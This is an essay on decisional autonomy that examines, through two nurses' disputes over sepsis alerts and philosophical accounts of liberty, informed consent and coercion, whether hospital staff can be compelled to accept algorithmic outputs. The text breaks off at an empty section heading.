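# Decisional autonomy and the pressure to accept algorithmic decisions

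## What does it mean to govern one's own decisions?

Decisional autonomy is a person's power to make decisions for their own reasons, free of control by others. Philosophers, doctors and lawyers argued about it long before computers were used to make decisions, mostly over cases in which one person overrules another, such as a physician who treats a patient against her will. Software now supplies risk scores, warnings and recommendations to people who make decisions about patients, defendants and benefit claimants. Some of these decision-makers say they cannot, in practice, reject the software's output. Whether they have lost autonomy, and which part of it, depends on how autonomy is defined.

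### Two sepsis alerts

Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, California, received an alert that one of her patients had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. She was sure that the alert was wrong and that the algorithm had not accounted for the patient's leukemia. According to *Nurses vs. AI*, Becker's Hospital Review's summary of a June 2023 Wall Street Journal story, she said hospital rules required nurses to follow a protocol once the system had flagged a patient for sepsis. She needed a doctor's approval to override the alert, and she believed she could be disciplined if she was wrong. So she drew the patient's blood, which could expose him to infection and add to his costs. The test came back negative. "I can't know why. I just have to do it," she said of such alerts, and she described moral distress at knowing the right thing to do and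 being unable to do it.

UC Davis described its rules differently. The hospital told the newspaper that it treats algorithms as a starting point, that it recommends but does not require blood tests after a sepsis alert, and that it does not discipline nurses for an override unless it is "blatantly against standards of care." It said a nurse who feels strongly that a protocol makes no sense for a patient should use her clinical judgement and contact the physician. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a hospital's rules can let nurses override an algorithm while the nurses on a ward believe they can't. Even by the hospital's account, a nurse who disagrees is expected to contact a doctor.

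*AI enters the exam room* (Schellmann, 2026), an article in Scientific American, describes a dispute over a sepsis alert at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada. Adam Hart, a nurse, was helping in the emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's system flagged her for sepsis, and the charge nurse, who was directing the work, told Hart to start intravenous fluids at once. Hart then saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and he warned that fluid given rapidly could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway because of the alert, but he refused. A physician overheard the argument and ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

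An earlier Associated Press report, *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* (Perrone, 2025), describes the physician's intervention as leading to a slow infusion of fluids and does not mention dopamine. The reports agree on the events that matter here: an alert, an instruction to follow the protocol, a bedside objection, and a doctor who stepped in. The hospital declined to discuss the case and told Scientific American that AI "supports, not supersedes" the judgement of its staff.

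Both stories come from nurses with a grievance, one of whom, Beebe, is also a union representative, and the stories do not show how common such conflicts are. In a survey of 1,042 registered nurses by National Nurses United, the largest nursing union in the United States, 24 percent said AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were against their patients' interests. The union campaigns against these systems, and the figure measures only what nurses believed. Hospitals have a reason to want nurses to obey a sepsis protocol quickly, since sepsis kills many patients and early treatment is critical.

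### Self-government and its senses

Autonomy means self-government. The Greeks applied the word to city-states that ruled themselves, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, it became widely used for people during the European Enlightenment. Immanuel Kant gave it a strict moral meaning, in which a rational will imposes the moral law on itself. Most recent philosophers write about personal autonomy, a looser idea that can apply to any part of a person's life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes a person as having this kind of autonomy when the considerations and desires that direct her are in some sense her own, and not simply imposed from outside.

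The philosopher Joel Feinberg found four meanings in this one word, and Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility*, use them to prepare an argument about algorithms:

- **A capacity.** A person can assess facts and make reasoned decisions. Nearly all adults can, and a hostage keeps the capacity while his captors hold him.
- **Its exercise.** A person actually examines her values and steers by them. The hostage cannot do much of this until he gets out.
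- **An ideal.** A person governs herself well, in a way that fits her responsibilities to the people around her.
- **A right.** A person has a claim that others recognise her as able to govern herself and leave certain decisions to her.

Much confusion about AI and autonomy comes from sliding between autonomy as a capacity, as the exercise of that capacity, as a right, and as an ideal. Beebe kept her capacity despite the sepsis alert, since she reasoned about the leukemia and reached a conclusion, but she lost the exercise of it in one matter. National Nurses United (2024) demands that nurses be able to override AI when clinically appropriate, without the threat of discipline, which is a demand for autonomy as a right. The ideal of autonomy is a useful check on that demand. A nurse who ignored every protocol would have more room to act, but that alone would not make her better at governing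 herself as a nurse, because other people depend on her doing what she has agreed to do.

Autonomy also varies in scope. Rubel and colleagues imagine Ali, who runs most of her life as she pleases but whose employer keeps assigning her to projects she dislikes and ignores her requests for a change. Ali has global autonomy, over her life as a whole, but lacks local autonomy over her work. They also imagine Bari, who lives in an isolated community that expects her to care for relatives, cook and obey her husband, though she has considerable latitude in how she does so. Bari has local autonomy but lacks global autonomy. Beebe is much more like Ali. She is an experienced nurse with a union post who clearly governs her own life, but she lost control of one decision about one patient. Such a limited loss can still be a wrong because, as Rubel and colleagues point out, coercion and manipulation can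 fail to treat someone as autonomous without greatly reducing her power to run her life.

Decisional autonomy is a form of local autonomy, exercised in making a decision. Ethicists distinguish it from executional autonomy, the ability to carry a decision out. A patient who has decided to go home but is too weak to walk to the door has decisional autonomy but lacks executional autonomy. Beebe, by contrast, knew what she wanted to do and was physically able to do it. But on her account, the authority to decide whether the blood test would happen lay with the protocol and the doctor, so she lacked decisional autonomy.

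### When a decision is one's own

Rubel and colleagues use the philosopher John Christman as their example of the psychological approach to autonomy. Christman sets two conditions for autonomy, and the first is competence. A competent person has some basic values, can form intentions to act on them, and can reflect critically on both. A delirious patient who pulls out his drip may badly want it gone, but he is not competent because he cannot connect that wish with the facts of his illness. Intense pain or fear can also temporarily take away the competence of people who usually reason well.

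A person meets the second condition, authenticity, if she would not feel alienated from her values and motives after reflecting on them at length, including on how she came to have them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a smoker who enjoys smoking but wishes he did not want to. His reasoning is sound, but he disowns the desire that moves him, and he is not autonomous about smoking as long as he cannot change the habit.

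Authenticity is the harder condition to define. The smoker example comes from Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin's influential theory that a desire is truly mine if I approve of having it. Critics ask where the approval came from. If other people instilled it, it needs further approval, and so on without end. The philosopher Thomas Hill described a Deferential Wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers, moves to the city that suits his career, and counts her own interests as less important than his. She seems to approve of all this wholeheartedly, so her desires appear to meet the theory's test, but many philosophers think they should not. One proposed fix is Christman's requirement that reflection cover a value's history. Biomedical ethicists mostly avoid the dispute by testing single choices, asking whether the person acted intentionally, with understanding and without controlling influence.

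Beebe seems to satisfy both of Christman's conditions. She reasoned competently and, on reflection, stood by her objection, but she still drew the blood. Rubel and colleagues describe a case that helps explain this, in which an employee must work unpaid hours or lose her job. The employee genuinely prefers to keep her job, but her choice is not autonomous because her employer has illegitimately and coercively narrowed her options. If the rules at UC Davis were as Beebe understood them, her position resembled the employee's in structure but differed in legitimacy. Unpaid work serves only the employer, whereas a sepsis protocol exists to save patients, and a hospital may fairly ask its nurses to accept some instructions they would not have given themselves.

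### Freedom from interference and control over oneself

An outside obstacle stopped Beebe, and philosophers usually discuss such obstacles under the heading of liberty. (Constitutional lawyers use "liberty" for a protected freedom from interference by the state.) Berlin (1958), in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, separated two questions that people tend to confuse. Negative liberty concerns how much a person can do without interference by others. Positive liberty concerns who or what determines that she does one thing rather than another. Berlin held that only other human beings can take political liberty away, so a man who cannot jump more than ten feet in the air is not unfree to do so. On that view, the sepsis alert by itself coerced nobody. If anyone narrowed the nurses' liberty, it was the people who attached a protocol to the alert and the people who enforced it.

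A person can have negative liberty without positive liberty. Berlin's example is a liberal-minded despot who allows his subjects a wide area of personal freedom but no part in their own government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) describes a driver who turns left at a fork and then right at a crossroads. There are no roadblocks and nobody is forcing her, so she has full negative liberty. But she is not in control of where she is going, because she is addicted to cigarettes and desperate to reach the tobacco shop before it closes, even though the detour will probably make her miss a train to an appointment she cares about very much.

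People who work with AI can be in the driver's position. Jeff Breslin, who trains nurses at a hospital in Lansing, Michigan, told the Wall Street Journal that newer nurses often trust the algorithm over their own observations. Suppose one of them works on a ward with no binding protocol and no threat of discipline, and follows every alert without thinking. No one is interfering with her, but unless she has her own reasons for trusting the system, she is not governing her decisions. Beebe, by contrast, had made up her own mind but could not act on it. Abolishing mandatory protocols would therefore help Beebe, but not the nurse who never questions an alert.

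Berlin distrusted positive liberty. If freedom means control by one's rational self, then a ruler can claim to know what that rational self wants, force people to do it, and call them free. Berlin accepted that coercing someone for her own good may sometimes benefit her, but he rejected the further claim that, because her "real" self agreed, she was not coerced. Anyone who installs a very accurate system could make the same argument. A hospital might defend a rule that nurses must follow a good algorithm by pointing out that patients do better. It could not justifiably add that the nurses are following their own judgement because they would agree with the algorithm if they were better informed. Christman tries to keep the idea of positive liberty while avoiding this danger. He looks only at how a person formed her desires, whether through reflection on real options or through pressure, manipulation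 or ignorance, and not at whether those desires are correct.

Feminist philosophers developed relational accounts of autonomy in reaction to an older ideal of the self-sufficient individual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* sorts these accounts into two families. Causal accounts hold that relationships and upbringing help or hinder the growth of a person's capacities, which hardly anyone denies. Constitutive accounts make the stronger claim that a person's social position is part of what autonomy is. Marina Oshana, who defends a constitutive account, describes a wife who has chosen a subservient life, has reflected on it and finds it gratifying, but has no say in the family's important decisions. Oshana denies that this woman is autonomous, because she lacks the actual power to run her life. Oshana also requires that a person be able, without risking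 reprisal, to pursue aims that more powerful people do not share. Hart's view prevailed because a physician happened to overhear an argument. By Oshana's test, a nurse whose objection succeeds only when a sympathetic superior is within earshot has little power over the decision, even when she gets her way. Oshana is writing about whole lives, however, so applying her test to one decision on a ward stretches it somewhat. Her critics reply that constitutive accounts are too quick to overrule people who have thought about their constraints and accepted them. Uma Narayan, writing about women who veil, objects to treating them as "compliant dupes of patriarchy."

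### What the system puts out, and who is on each side of it

The European Union's AI Act lists predictions, content, recommendations and decisions among the outputs of an AI system, according to Privacy World's *Understanding the Scope of Artificial Intelligence (AI) System Definition* (2025). In hospitals, software that gives clinicians such output about a patient is called clinical decision support. A score rates something, such as a patient's risk. Concern, a system from Columbia University, rates patients as high risk, at risk or no risk based on how often nurses check on them and what the nurses write down. Patricia Dykes, a research director at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, which uses Concern, says that it prompts nurses to work out what is going on and that such tools can increase their autonomy. An alert interrupts someone, typically because a score has crossed a threshold.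 A recommendation names an action to take. A fully automated decision takes effect with no person in between. Scientific American describes products that come close to this, marketed as able to adjust a patient's oxygen or reorder an emergency-room queue with little human input, and a pilot project in Utah in which a chatbot renews prescriptions.

An alert that a strict rule requires a nurse to follow leaves her less room to decide than a detailed recommendation she may ignore. In both of the nurses' cases, the software produced only an alert, "which a protocol turned into an order," in Scientific American's words. These cases are evidence against ranking the types of output by how much they threaten autonomy, with scores as the least harmful.

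Engineers and legislators also call systems "autonomous," but they mean much less by the word. The AI Act covers systems with varying levels of autonomy, and the European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain the phrase, in the Act's own terms, as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement." A machine meets that description if it can run without someone supervising each step, whether or not it has values or reasons of its own. A hospital therefore can't infer from a system's greater autonomy whether its staff and patients govern themselves more or less.

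Any such output involves a decision-maker, who uses it in deciding, and a decision subject, the person being decided about. Beebe, Hart, a judge with a risk score and a caseworker with a fraud flag are all decision-makers. Beebe worried about discipline, while her patient was the one who had blood drawn. Their claims to autonomy have different grounds. A patient's claim concerns his own body and life, where Berlin's liberals thought we should pursue "our own good in our own way." A nurse's authority over a blood test comes with her job and exists largely for the patient's sake, so an employer or a legislature can limit it for reasons that would never justify overriding the patient. Becker's Hospital Review and Scientific American report in some detail what the nurses wanted, but do not mention what the patients wanted. By the nurses' accounts, their own judgement matched the patients' interests,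 but the two can diverge, as when a nurse confidently overrides a correct alert.

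## How does biomedical ethics test whether a choice is autonomous?

Doctors need a patient's permission before they operate, but that permission is worth little if the patient misunderstood the operation or someone frightened her into agreeing. Biomedical ethicists therefore wanted a test for single choices that a doctor could apply without settling what it means to govern a whole life. The best-known version is by the American ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, in *Respect for Autonomy*, a chapter of their textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. They hold that virtually all theories of autonomy require liberty, meaning independence from controlling influences, and agency, meaning the capacity for intentional action. They add that theorists disagree about what these two conditions mean and whether autonomy requires anything more.

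Beauchamp and Childress judge choices rather than people because a capable person can fail to govern herself on a particular occasion. In their example, a patient who is able to decide signs a consent form without reading it. She has not autonomously authorised the procedure, because she doesn't know what it involves. At most she has autonomously decided to trust her doctor. Conversely, a psychiatric patient whom a court has declared incompetent may still act autonomously when he states which meals he prefers, refuses a drug or telephones a friend.

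### Intention, understanding and freedom from control

Beauchamp had developed the test with another American ethicist, Ruth Faden. In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), they treat an action as autonomous when the person acts intentionally, with understanding, and free of controlling influences.

Intention is the easiest condition to meet. An act is intentional if it matches the person's own plan, so a patient who swallows the wrong pill by accident did not intentionally take that drug. A reluctant act can still be intentional. A man who agrees to have his leg amputated does so on purpose, even though he wishes he didn't have to and foresees consequences he does not want.

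Understanding can fail because of illness, irrationality, immaturity or a bad explanation. A person can also understand a procedure without anyone explaining it to her. In their chapter *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* (1986), Faden and Beauchamp point out that a physician who undergoes a procedure she already knows well could give informed consent with no disclosure. Freedom from control fails when other people, or an internal state such as mental illness, take away a person's self-direction.

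Beauchamp and Childress treat autonomy as a matter of degree because, although a person either acts intentionally or doesn't, her understanding and her freedom from control can vary. Hardly anyone makes a fully informed choice free of all influence, so doctors who required one could respect almost no patient's decision. Doctors need only a "substantially autonomous" choice, made with enough understanding and enough freedom from control for the purpose at hand. How much is enough depends on the kind of decision, such as whether to have surgery, which university to attend or whom to hire. Beauchamp and Childress leave the threshold to be set in each context and concede that it may look arbitrary, so two people can agree on every fact about a choice and still disagree about whether it was autonomous.

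For informed consent, Faden and Beauchamp also require authorisation, which means using whatever right or power one has to let another person act, and taking on some responsibility for the result. They imagine a patient, John, who goes along with a treatment plan because his doctor has ordered it. John assents by submitting to the order, without giving anyone permission.

Institutions often use "informed consent" in a different sense, to mean any consent that satisfies their own rules. Consent can qualify in one sense but not the other. Faden and Beauchamp describe Carol, a well-informed nineteen-year-old who agrees to give a kidney to her badly injured twin in a state where the legal age of consent to surgery is twenty-one. Her decision is substantially autonomous, but it has no legal effect.

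### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Faden and Beauchamp sort the ways of influencing someone into persuasion, manipulation and coercion. Persuasion means offering reasons, and it does not control a choice because the listener weighs the reasons and is free to reject them. Adam Hart was trying to persuade the charge nurse when he objected to the fluids, and she rejected his reasons.

In the 1994 edition of their textbook, Beauchamp and Childress define coercion as one person's intentional use of a credible and severe threat of harm or force to control another. Philosophers dispute what makes a proposal a threat and whether an offer can coerce. A coerced person may reason perfectly well. She gives in because someone has made the consequences of refusal worse than she can reasonably bear, so her view of the act itself no longer determines what she does.

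Manipulation covers most forms of influence between persuasion and coercion. *In the Literature* (2002), an article in the American Medical Association's ethics journal, summarises a study in which Nelson and Merz distinguish manipulation of options, manipulation of information and psychological manipulation. Researchers manipulate information, for instance, when they tell a patient only about the trial treatment they want her to choose.

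Whether a manipulated choice is still substantially the person's own depends on how well she could resist the manipulation. A surgeon who mentions a 90 percent survival rate but not the 10 percent death rate is steering his patient, but she can work out the death rate herself. A patient who is never told that another treatment exists has no such way to resist. For coercion, Faden and Beauchamp use what they call a subjective criterion of resistibility, under which the same threat may control one person but not another. This criterion realistically allows for differences between people, but it is hard for an outsider to apply.

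### Making a decision and carrying it out

A patient can pass all these tests and still lack executional autonomy, the ability to carry out a decision. For example, a woman who needs help to get out of bed can still decide when to get up. Collopy argued in 1988 that conflicts over autonomy in long-term care can arise when people overlook basic distinctions within the concept. His best-known distinction is between decisional and executional autonomy. Health Care Ethics USA, a Catholic journal, describes frail old people who lack only executional autonomy as one of the greatest challenges for caregivers, both at home and in institutions. The danger is that staff will treat their weakness as a reason to decide for them.

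When clinicians assess a patient's autonomy, they look almost entirely at whether he can deliberate and choose. But people with several chronic conditions often agree to a complicated treatment and then fail to follow it because they cannot plan, order and carry out the tasks. Naik and colleagues call this ability executive autonomy and want clinicians to assess it too.

Scanlan and Kerridge (2009), in *Autonomy and Chronic Illness*, reply that Naik and colleagues' idea is not new. The British ethicist Raanan Gillon had already distinguished autonomy of thought, of will and of action. In his terms, the patients Naik and colleagues describe have autonomy of thought and will but lack autonomy of action. Beauchamp and Childress's concept of "agency" also partly overlaps with the idea. Scanlan and Kerridge further object that Naik and colleagues discuss neurobiology but not the social side of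 illness.

Scanlan and Kerridge may be right about the textbooks, but a distinction drawn there does not answer Naik and colleagues' complaint, which is about what clinicians do. The greater worry is that a wider test, which requires patients to be able to carry out a plan in order to count as autonomous, would let a doctor disregard someone who decides clearly but copes badly. *What deserves our respect*, a paper on chronic illness, warns that new accounts of autonomy could encourage undue interference with such patients. *Autonomies in Interaction*, a paper on why patients don't follow treatment, suggests a better use for the distinction. It argues that people can exercise their capacities only in the right surroundings. A patient who can't manage her pills may need a simpler schedule or a visiting nurse, and she can accept either without giving up the decision.

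### Are the chooser's values her own?

The standard test contains no condition about a person's values. Walker, in *Medical Ethics Needs a New View of Autonomy*, objects that its defenders never examine "how the self or the will rules itself." They require intention, by which they mean little more than doing something on purpose. Her example is Desiree, who impulsively wants cosmetic surgery although she firmly believes that it is immoral and that women should be accepted as they are. Desiree could pass the test by booking the operation on purpose, with full information and under no threat.

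The Oxford philosopher Jonathan Pugh takes up her objection in *Autonomy, Rationality, and Contemporary Bioethics* (2020). He describes Jane, a drug addict who knows that drugs will destroy the career and marriage she values, and who feels alienated from what she is doing whenever she takes them. Beauchamp and Childress can say that Jane is not autonomous, because they list drug addiction among the controlling influences. But Pugh objects that they never explain what addiction, threats and lies have in common, so nobody can tell whether a new kind of influence belongs on the list. The common feature can't just be that these influences determine what a person does. As Walker observes, love and moral commitment can also leave someone feeling that she has no alternative, and these are some of the clearest cases of acting autonomously.

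Pugh therefore adds a condition he calls rationalist authenticity. On his account, decisional autonomy has a cognitive element, which concerns the person's beliefs and understanding, and a reflective element, which concerns whether the desire that moves her is her own. A desire is her own, roughly, if it rests on what she believes she has reason to want and fits with the rest of what she values. Jane's desire for drugs does not meet this condition, because she believes she has far more reason to keep her marriage. Pugh does not require anyone to value the right things, so a person can be autonomous and unwise. Unlike the standard test, his account also gives autonomy a practical dimension, the ability to act on one's decisions.

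Beauchamp and Childress deliberately did not require authenticity. They argue that a strong desire can make a person approve of it, as when an alcoholic's craving leads him to endorse his drinking, so approval does not reliably distinguish autonomous desires from others. They also think the requirement is too demanding. People buy snacks without ever reflecting on their desire for them, and some cheat on a spouse while wishing they were not the sort of person who does, yet almost everyone regards these acts as autonomous. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska describes a dying patient who had always said he would refuse invasive treatment but then asks for it because he finds he cares more than he expected about a few extra days. A doctor who held him to his settled values to respect his autonomy would be overriding his choice.

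Pugh accepts that a theory can err either by denying authority to people whose decisions deserve respect or by granting it to harmful decisions that are not really autonomous. Beauchamp and Childress's caution seems right for deciding which patients a doctor may overrule. An English judge, Lord Donaldson, held that a competent patient may refuse treatment for reasons that are "rational, irrational, unknown or even non-existent," and a doctor who could inspect those reasons would have a great deal of power. But Pugh's criticism of the bare list still holds, because Beauchamp and Childress drew up their examples of control with threats, lies and illness in mind, and a computer alert backed by a workplace rule is not obviously any of these.

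### Depending on other people

Relational theorists also criticize this test for relying on the idea of a self-sufficient individual. If every influence counts against a choice, a woman who leaves a hard decision to her children seems to fall short of autonomy. Yet many people want to decide this way. In a study of 800 elderly Americans that Beauchamp and Childress discuss, 65 percent of European Americans and 60 percent of African Americans thought the patient should make decisions about life support, but only 41 percent of Mexican Americans and 28 percent of Korean Americans did. The Mexican and Korean Americans tended to think the family should decide.

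Beauchamp and Childress hold that patients have a right to choose but no duty to do so. A patient can autonomously hand the decision to her family, and it is sensible to ask her whether she wants to. They also hold that following an authority can be autonomous. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion because of his church's teaching acts autonomously if he accepts the church as a legitimate source of direction, and so does a patient who chooses to follow medical advice.

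This answers the objection that the test penalises dependence as such. But an upbringing can teach someone to give way so habitually that no single moment of pressure stands out, and a test for single choices may miss that. Beauchamp and Childress mostly leave oppressive relationships to their principles of justice. However, they describe one patient with a bad back who wanted to wear a brace, which had worked for her before. Her surgeon, the only one in the city suited to treat her, pressed her to have an operation and asked her to sign the form. Unlike a patient who trusts her surgeon but could still refuse, she was frightened and deferential by temperament and could not bring herself to say no. Nobody threatened her, but Beauchamp and Childress conclude that she was not competent to choose on that occasion.

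### Beebe's blood test

Melissa Beebe, the oncology nurse who drew blood after a sepsis alert she believed was false, clearly acted intentionally. She foresaw that the needle might expose her patient to infection. She wished she did not have to use it, but she used it on purpose. Like the amputee's reluctance, her moral distress does not make the act less intentional.

Beebe's understanding is harder to judge, because she understood the blood test but not the alert. She knew what the test was for, what downsides it might have for the patient and why she thought it pointless. She said she could not know why the algorithm had flagged him. That need not matter in itself, since nurses sensibly rely on laboratory results without knowing the chemistry, but a nurse does need some idea of how far to trust a result for a particular patient. Beebe suspected that the algorithm had ignored the patient's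 leukemia, and she apparently had no way to check. So she understood what she was doing well enough for the act to count as hers, but the alert gave her very little she could use as a reason of her own.

She had the same trouble with BioButton, a chest sensor that UC Davis tried and then dropped. Describing herself as "a WHY nurse," she told Scientific American that the sensor flagged changes in vital signs without specifics, and that managers had few clear answers when nurses asked how it would work on different body types.

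Whether Beebe's choice was controlled depends on whether nurses are punished for overrides, and she and UC Davis disagree about that. If the hospital is right that it does not punish nurses for ordinary overrides, then she faced no threat and misunderstood her options. In that case, her choice lacked adequate understanding rather than freedom from control, and managers could have fixed the problem by telling nurses plainly what they were allowed to do.

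Her belief may still have been reasonable. Bioethics Today's *Coercion, Power Relations, and the Expectations Patients Bring to Mental Health Treatment* discusses Mika, a patient who is reluctant to attend group therapy. In the same conversation, her psychiatrist mentions her application to an assisted living facility. She could perceive a threat even if he never says that one depends on the other. The article's proposed standard is what a reasonable patient would infer from the situation, and mere fear is not enough. By that standard, Beebe's case depends on what she had seen happen to nurses who overrode alerts, and the news reports do not record this. Other nurses do report restrictions on overriding AI. In the National Nurses United survey, among those who said AI had prompted them to act against their patients' interests, 31 percent said they could not override it, 34 percent said they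 needed permission, and only 17 percent said they were free to override it, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

If Beebe was right about the discipline, there was a threat, but it may not have been irresistible. Hart refused a direct instruction during an emergency. Under Faden and Beauchamp's subjective criterion, his refusal does not prove that Beebe could have done the same. Hart also had more reason to take the risk, because he feared that fluids would endanger his patient's life, whereas Beebe's patient faced a needle, a small risk of infection and a bill. A nurse may give way over a small harm because it isn't worth a fight, and that choice is made under pressure but is not fully controlled. On the available evidence, Beebe's decision to draw blood was partly controlled. Whether it was "substantially" autonomous depends on how severe the discipline would have been, which nobody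 has reported.

The prospect of discipline affected Beebe's decisional autonomy because it changed what she decided to do. One might object that her judgement remained free and that the rule stopped her only from acting on it, which would make this a failure of Pugh's practical dimension, but nobody physically restrained her or guided the needle. Pugh's authenticity condition explains her predicament no better than Christman's did, since wanting to keep her record clean is consistent with everything else she values.

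Another question is who controlled Beebe. In *Beyond Autonomy*, an article on coercion in clinical relationships, Bloche describes Faden and Beauchamp's model as requiring an agent who purposely negates someone's autonomy. Under that model, as under Berlin's view of liberty, the sepsis software itself controlled nobody. The model does apply to the people who wrote the protocol if they meant to make nurses test every flagged patient under threat of discipline. It does not cover a fear of discipline that developed on the ward without anyone intending it, although Beebe would have felt just as bound.

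### A test made for patients

Beauchamp and Childress wrote about patients and research subjects, and their account fits employees poorly in one respect, because most professional duties are enforced by sanctions. A pharmacist who would lose her licence for selling morphine without a prescription works under a severe and credible threat every day, and nobody thinks pharmacy needs reform for that reason. If freedom from control meant the absence of such threats, hardly any professional would act autonomously at work.

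Under their account of authority, a nurse who takes a job may autonomously accept her hospital's protocols as a legitimate source of direction, even if she will sometimes dislike them. Similarly, Faden and Beauchamp allow that a patient could autonomously authorise her physician to make all her treatment decisions, but they hold that a person must understand what she is authorising. A nurse who agreed to follow rules that senior clinicians had written, and whose reasons she could look up, has not clearly agreed to follow whatever alerts her employer later buys. Beebe's union contract let her ask for a formal discussion before the BioButton arrived. That discussion might have led to a real agreement if managers had been able to answer the nurses' questions.

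Failing the test also has different consequences for patients and employees. If a patient's consent to surgery was not substantially autonomous, the surgeon ordinarily has no permission to operate, however good the operation. But a hospital may have been right to insist that a nurse comply, even if her compliance was not substantially autonomous, because someone else's life was at stake. Respect for autonomy has only prima facie standing, as Beauchamp and Childress put it, and possible harm to others is one of the things that can override it. For employees, then, the test is more useful for identifying what undermined their autonomy than for judging whether the employer acted wrongly. It distinguishes a nurse who needs to know how reliable an alert is from one who needs protection against discipline.

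Faden and Beauchamp's idea of authorisation fits the nurses better than the three conditions do. A person who authorises something exercises authority and takes on responsibility at once. Beebe and Carol both reached autonomous judgements, but the rules, as Beebe understood them, gave those judgements no effect. Carol was left with no duties in the matter, while Beebe had to insert the needle herself. By her account, she had no authority to decline the test but could still expect to answer for what happened to the patient.

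## In what ways can a person be bound to accept an AI output?

Melissa Beebe said she drew blood because a hospital rule required it and she feared discipline. Other people accept a computer's output for different reasons. A surgeon may worry that a court will blame her if she ignores a risk score. A radiologist may believe that the software reads scans better than he does. A nurse at the end of a shift may accept an alert out of habit, and one with too many patients may have no time to do anything else. Any of these people might say they had to accept the output, though few of them would have been coerced.

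*Compulsion to accept* is a broader term that covers anyone who cannot decline an AI output without serious consequences or a breach of duty, and anyone who feels unable to decline one.

### Rules and penalties

Most recent philosophers of coercion start from Robert Nozick's 1969 essay on the subject, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* boils down to six conditions. Suppose a hospital wants its nurses to obey sepsis alerts. On Nozick's account, it coerces a nurse if and only if:

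1. The hospital aims to keep her from overriding the alert.
2. It communicates a claim to her.
3. The claim indicates that, if she overrides, the hospital will do something that makes overriding less desirable to her than complying.
4. She finds the claim credible.
5. She does not override.
6. Part of her reason is to make the penalty less likely.

On Beebe's own account, her case seems to meet the last three conditions. Her dispute with UC Davis is over the third.

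Nozick's account also implies that nobody coerced Adam Hart, the Nevada nurse who refused to give fluids, because he did not give in. Most theorists accept that coercion has to succeed, but some prefer to ask whether the attempt was coercive. The second question seems better for judging a workplace rule, because one nurse's refusal does not make a hospital's threat against all its nurses any milder.

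A hospital could also discourage overrides by paying a bonus for compliance. Most philosophers hold that threats coerce and offers do not, because only a threat would leave a person worse off than some baseline. Choosing the baseline is difficult. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats his slave every day and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morally ought to happen, since nobody should be beating the man. Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the slave himself would prefer.

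Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book *Coercion* is still the standard work, uses the moral baseline in a two-part test. A proposal is a threat if it would leave the person worse off than she ought to be, often by violating her rights. It coerces her if she also has no reasonable choice but to give in. Kiener's entry *Coercion*, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates this kind of view with an employer who coerces by saying "Sleep with me or I will fire you" but not by saying "Fulfil your duties at work or I will fire you".

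For Wertheimer, a sepsis rule is coercive only if it requires more than a nurse's duties properly include. If following the rule is a fair part of her job, a reprimand for refusing leaves her no worse off than she ought to be. But the hospital wrongs her if her job is to use clinical judgement and it punishes her for using it well.

Whether she has a reasonable choice depends partly on what the hospital wants her to do. A threat to trample someone's flowers does not entitle him to kill, as Kiener points out, but a threat to cut off his arm may entitle him to damage a car. So the prospect of a written warning might entitle Beebe to take an unnecessary blood sample, but it would hardly have entitled Hart to give fluids that he thought could end up in his patient's lungs.

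Critics complain that this way of defining coercion is circular. If we must know that a rule is illegitimate before we can call it coercive, we cannot then object to the rule because it is coercive. Other philosophers define coercion without moral terms, by the pressure a person feels or by the coercer's power over her. On their view, a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" is coercing someone, even though the threat is legitimate. A non-moral definition suits workplaces better because it lets us say that a hospital coerces its nurses and then ask separately, as Wertheimer does, whether the coercion is legitimate.

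### Who does the coercing?

According to Kiener, almost all theorists of coercion assume, like Berlin, that only people can coerce. That makes the employer the obvious candidate for the coercer. But the managers who wrote the rule had probably never heard of Beebe's patient, and Nozick ties coercion to a particular act that the coerced person avoids.

The philosopher Scott Anderson offers a way around this. He associates coercion with the power to enforce decisions about what other people do, so he can count standing threats, such as the criminal law, as coercive even when nobody can list the acts they prevented. His main examples are force and violence, and a hospital's power to discipline is much weaker, but a disciplinary rule has the same structure. The managers make a general threat, and the software determines when it applies. On Joel Feinberg's account, the employer would also be the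 coercer, because a coercer must have taken control of the relevant "option-switches," and the hospital controls whether an override leads to discipline.

A manager has the power to punish the nurse, but the software understandably gets the blame because her options shrink when an alert appears. Blaming the software fits what Anderson, in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, calls a "coercee-focused" account, which explains coercion by how the victim's situation changes.

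Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, offer a way to criticise software without treating it as a wrongdoer. Some norms concern how a thing ought to be. Hearts ought to pump blood and clocks ought to show the time, though neither has a duty to. AI systems, they argue, likewise ought to be such that they do not obstruct human autonomy. The duties fall on people, as when a clockmaker should make clocks that work and a seller should warn customers about an unreliable one. Engineers, salespeople, users and legislators have similar duties to see that AI systems are as they ought to be.

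They say, among other things, that a system should not "quasi-coerce" anyone. This norm is hard to apply to Beebe's case because nurses would be free to ignore the same software on a ward with no penalties, so an engineer could not find the quasi-coercion by inspecting the program. The norm makes more sense if it applies to the software together with the rules around it, in which case most of the duty to fix the problem falls on the hospital.

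### Pressure without a threat

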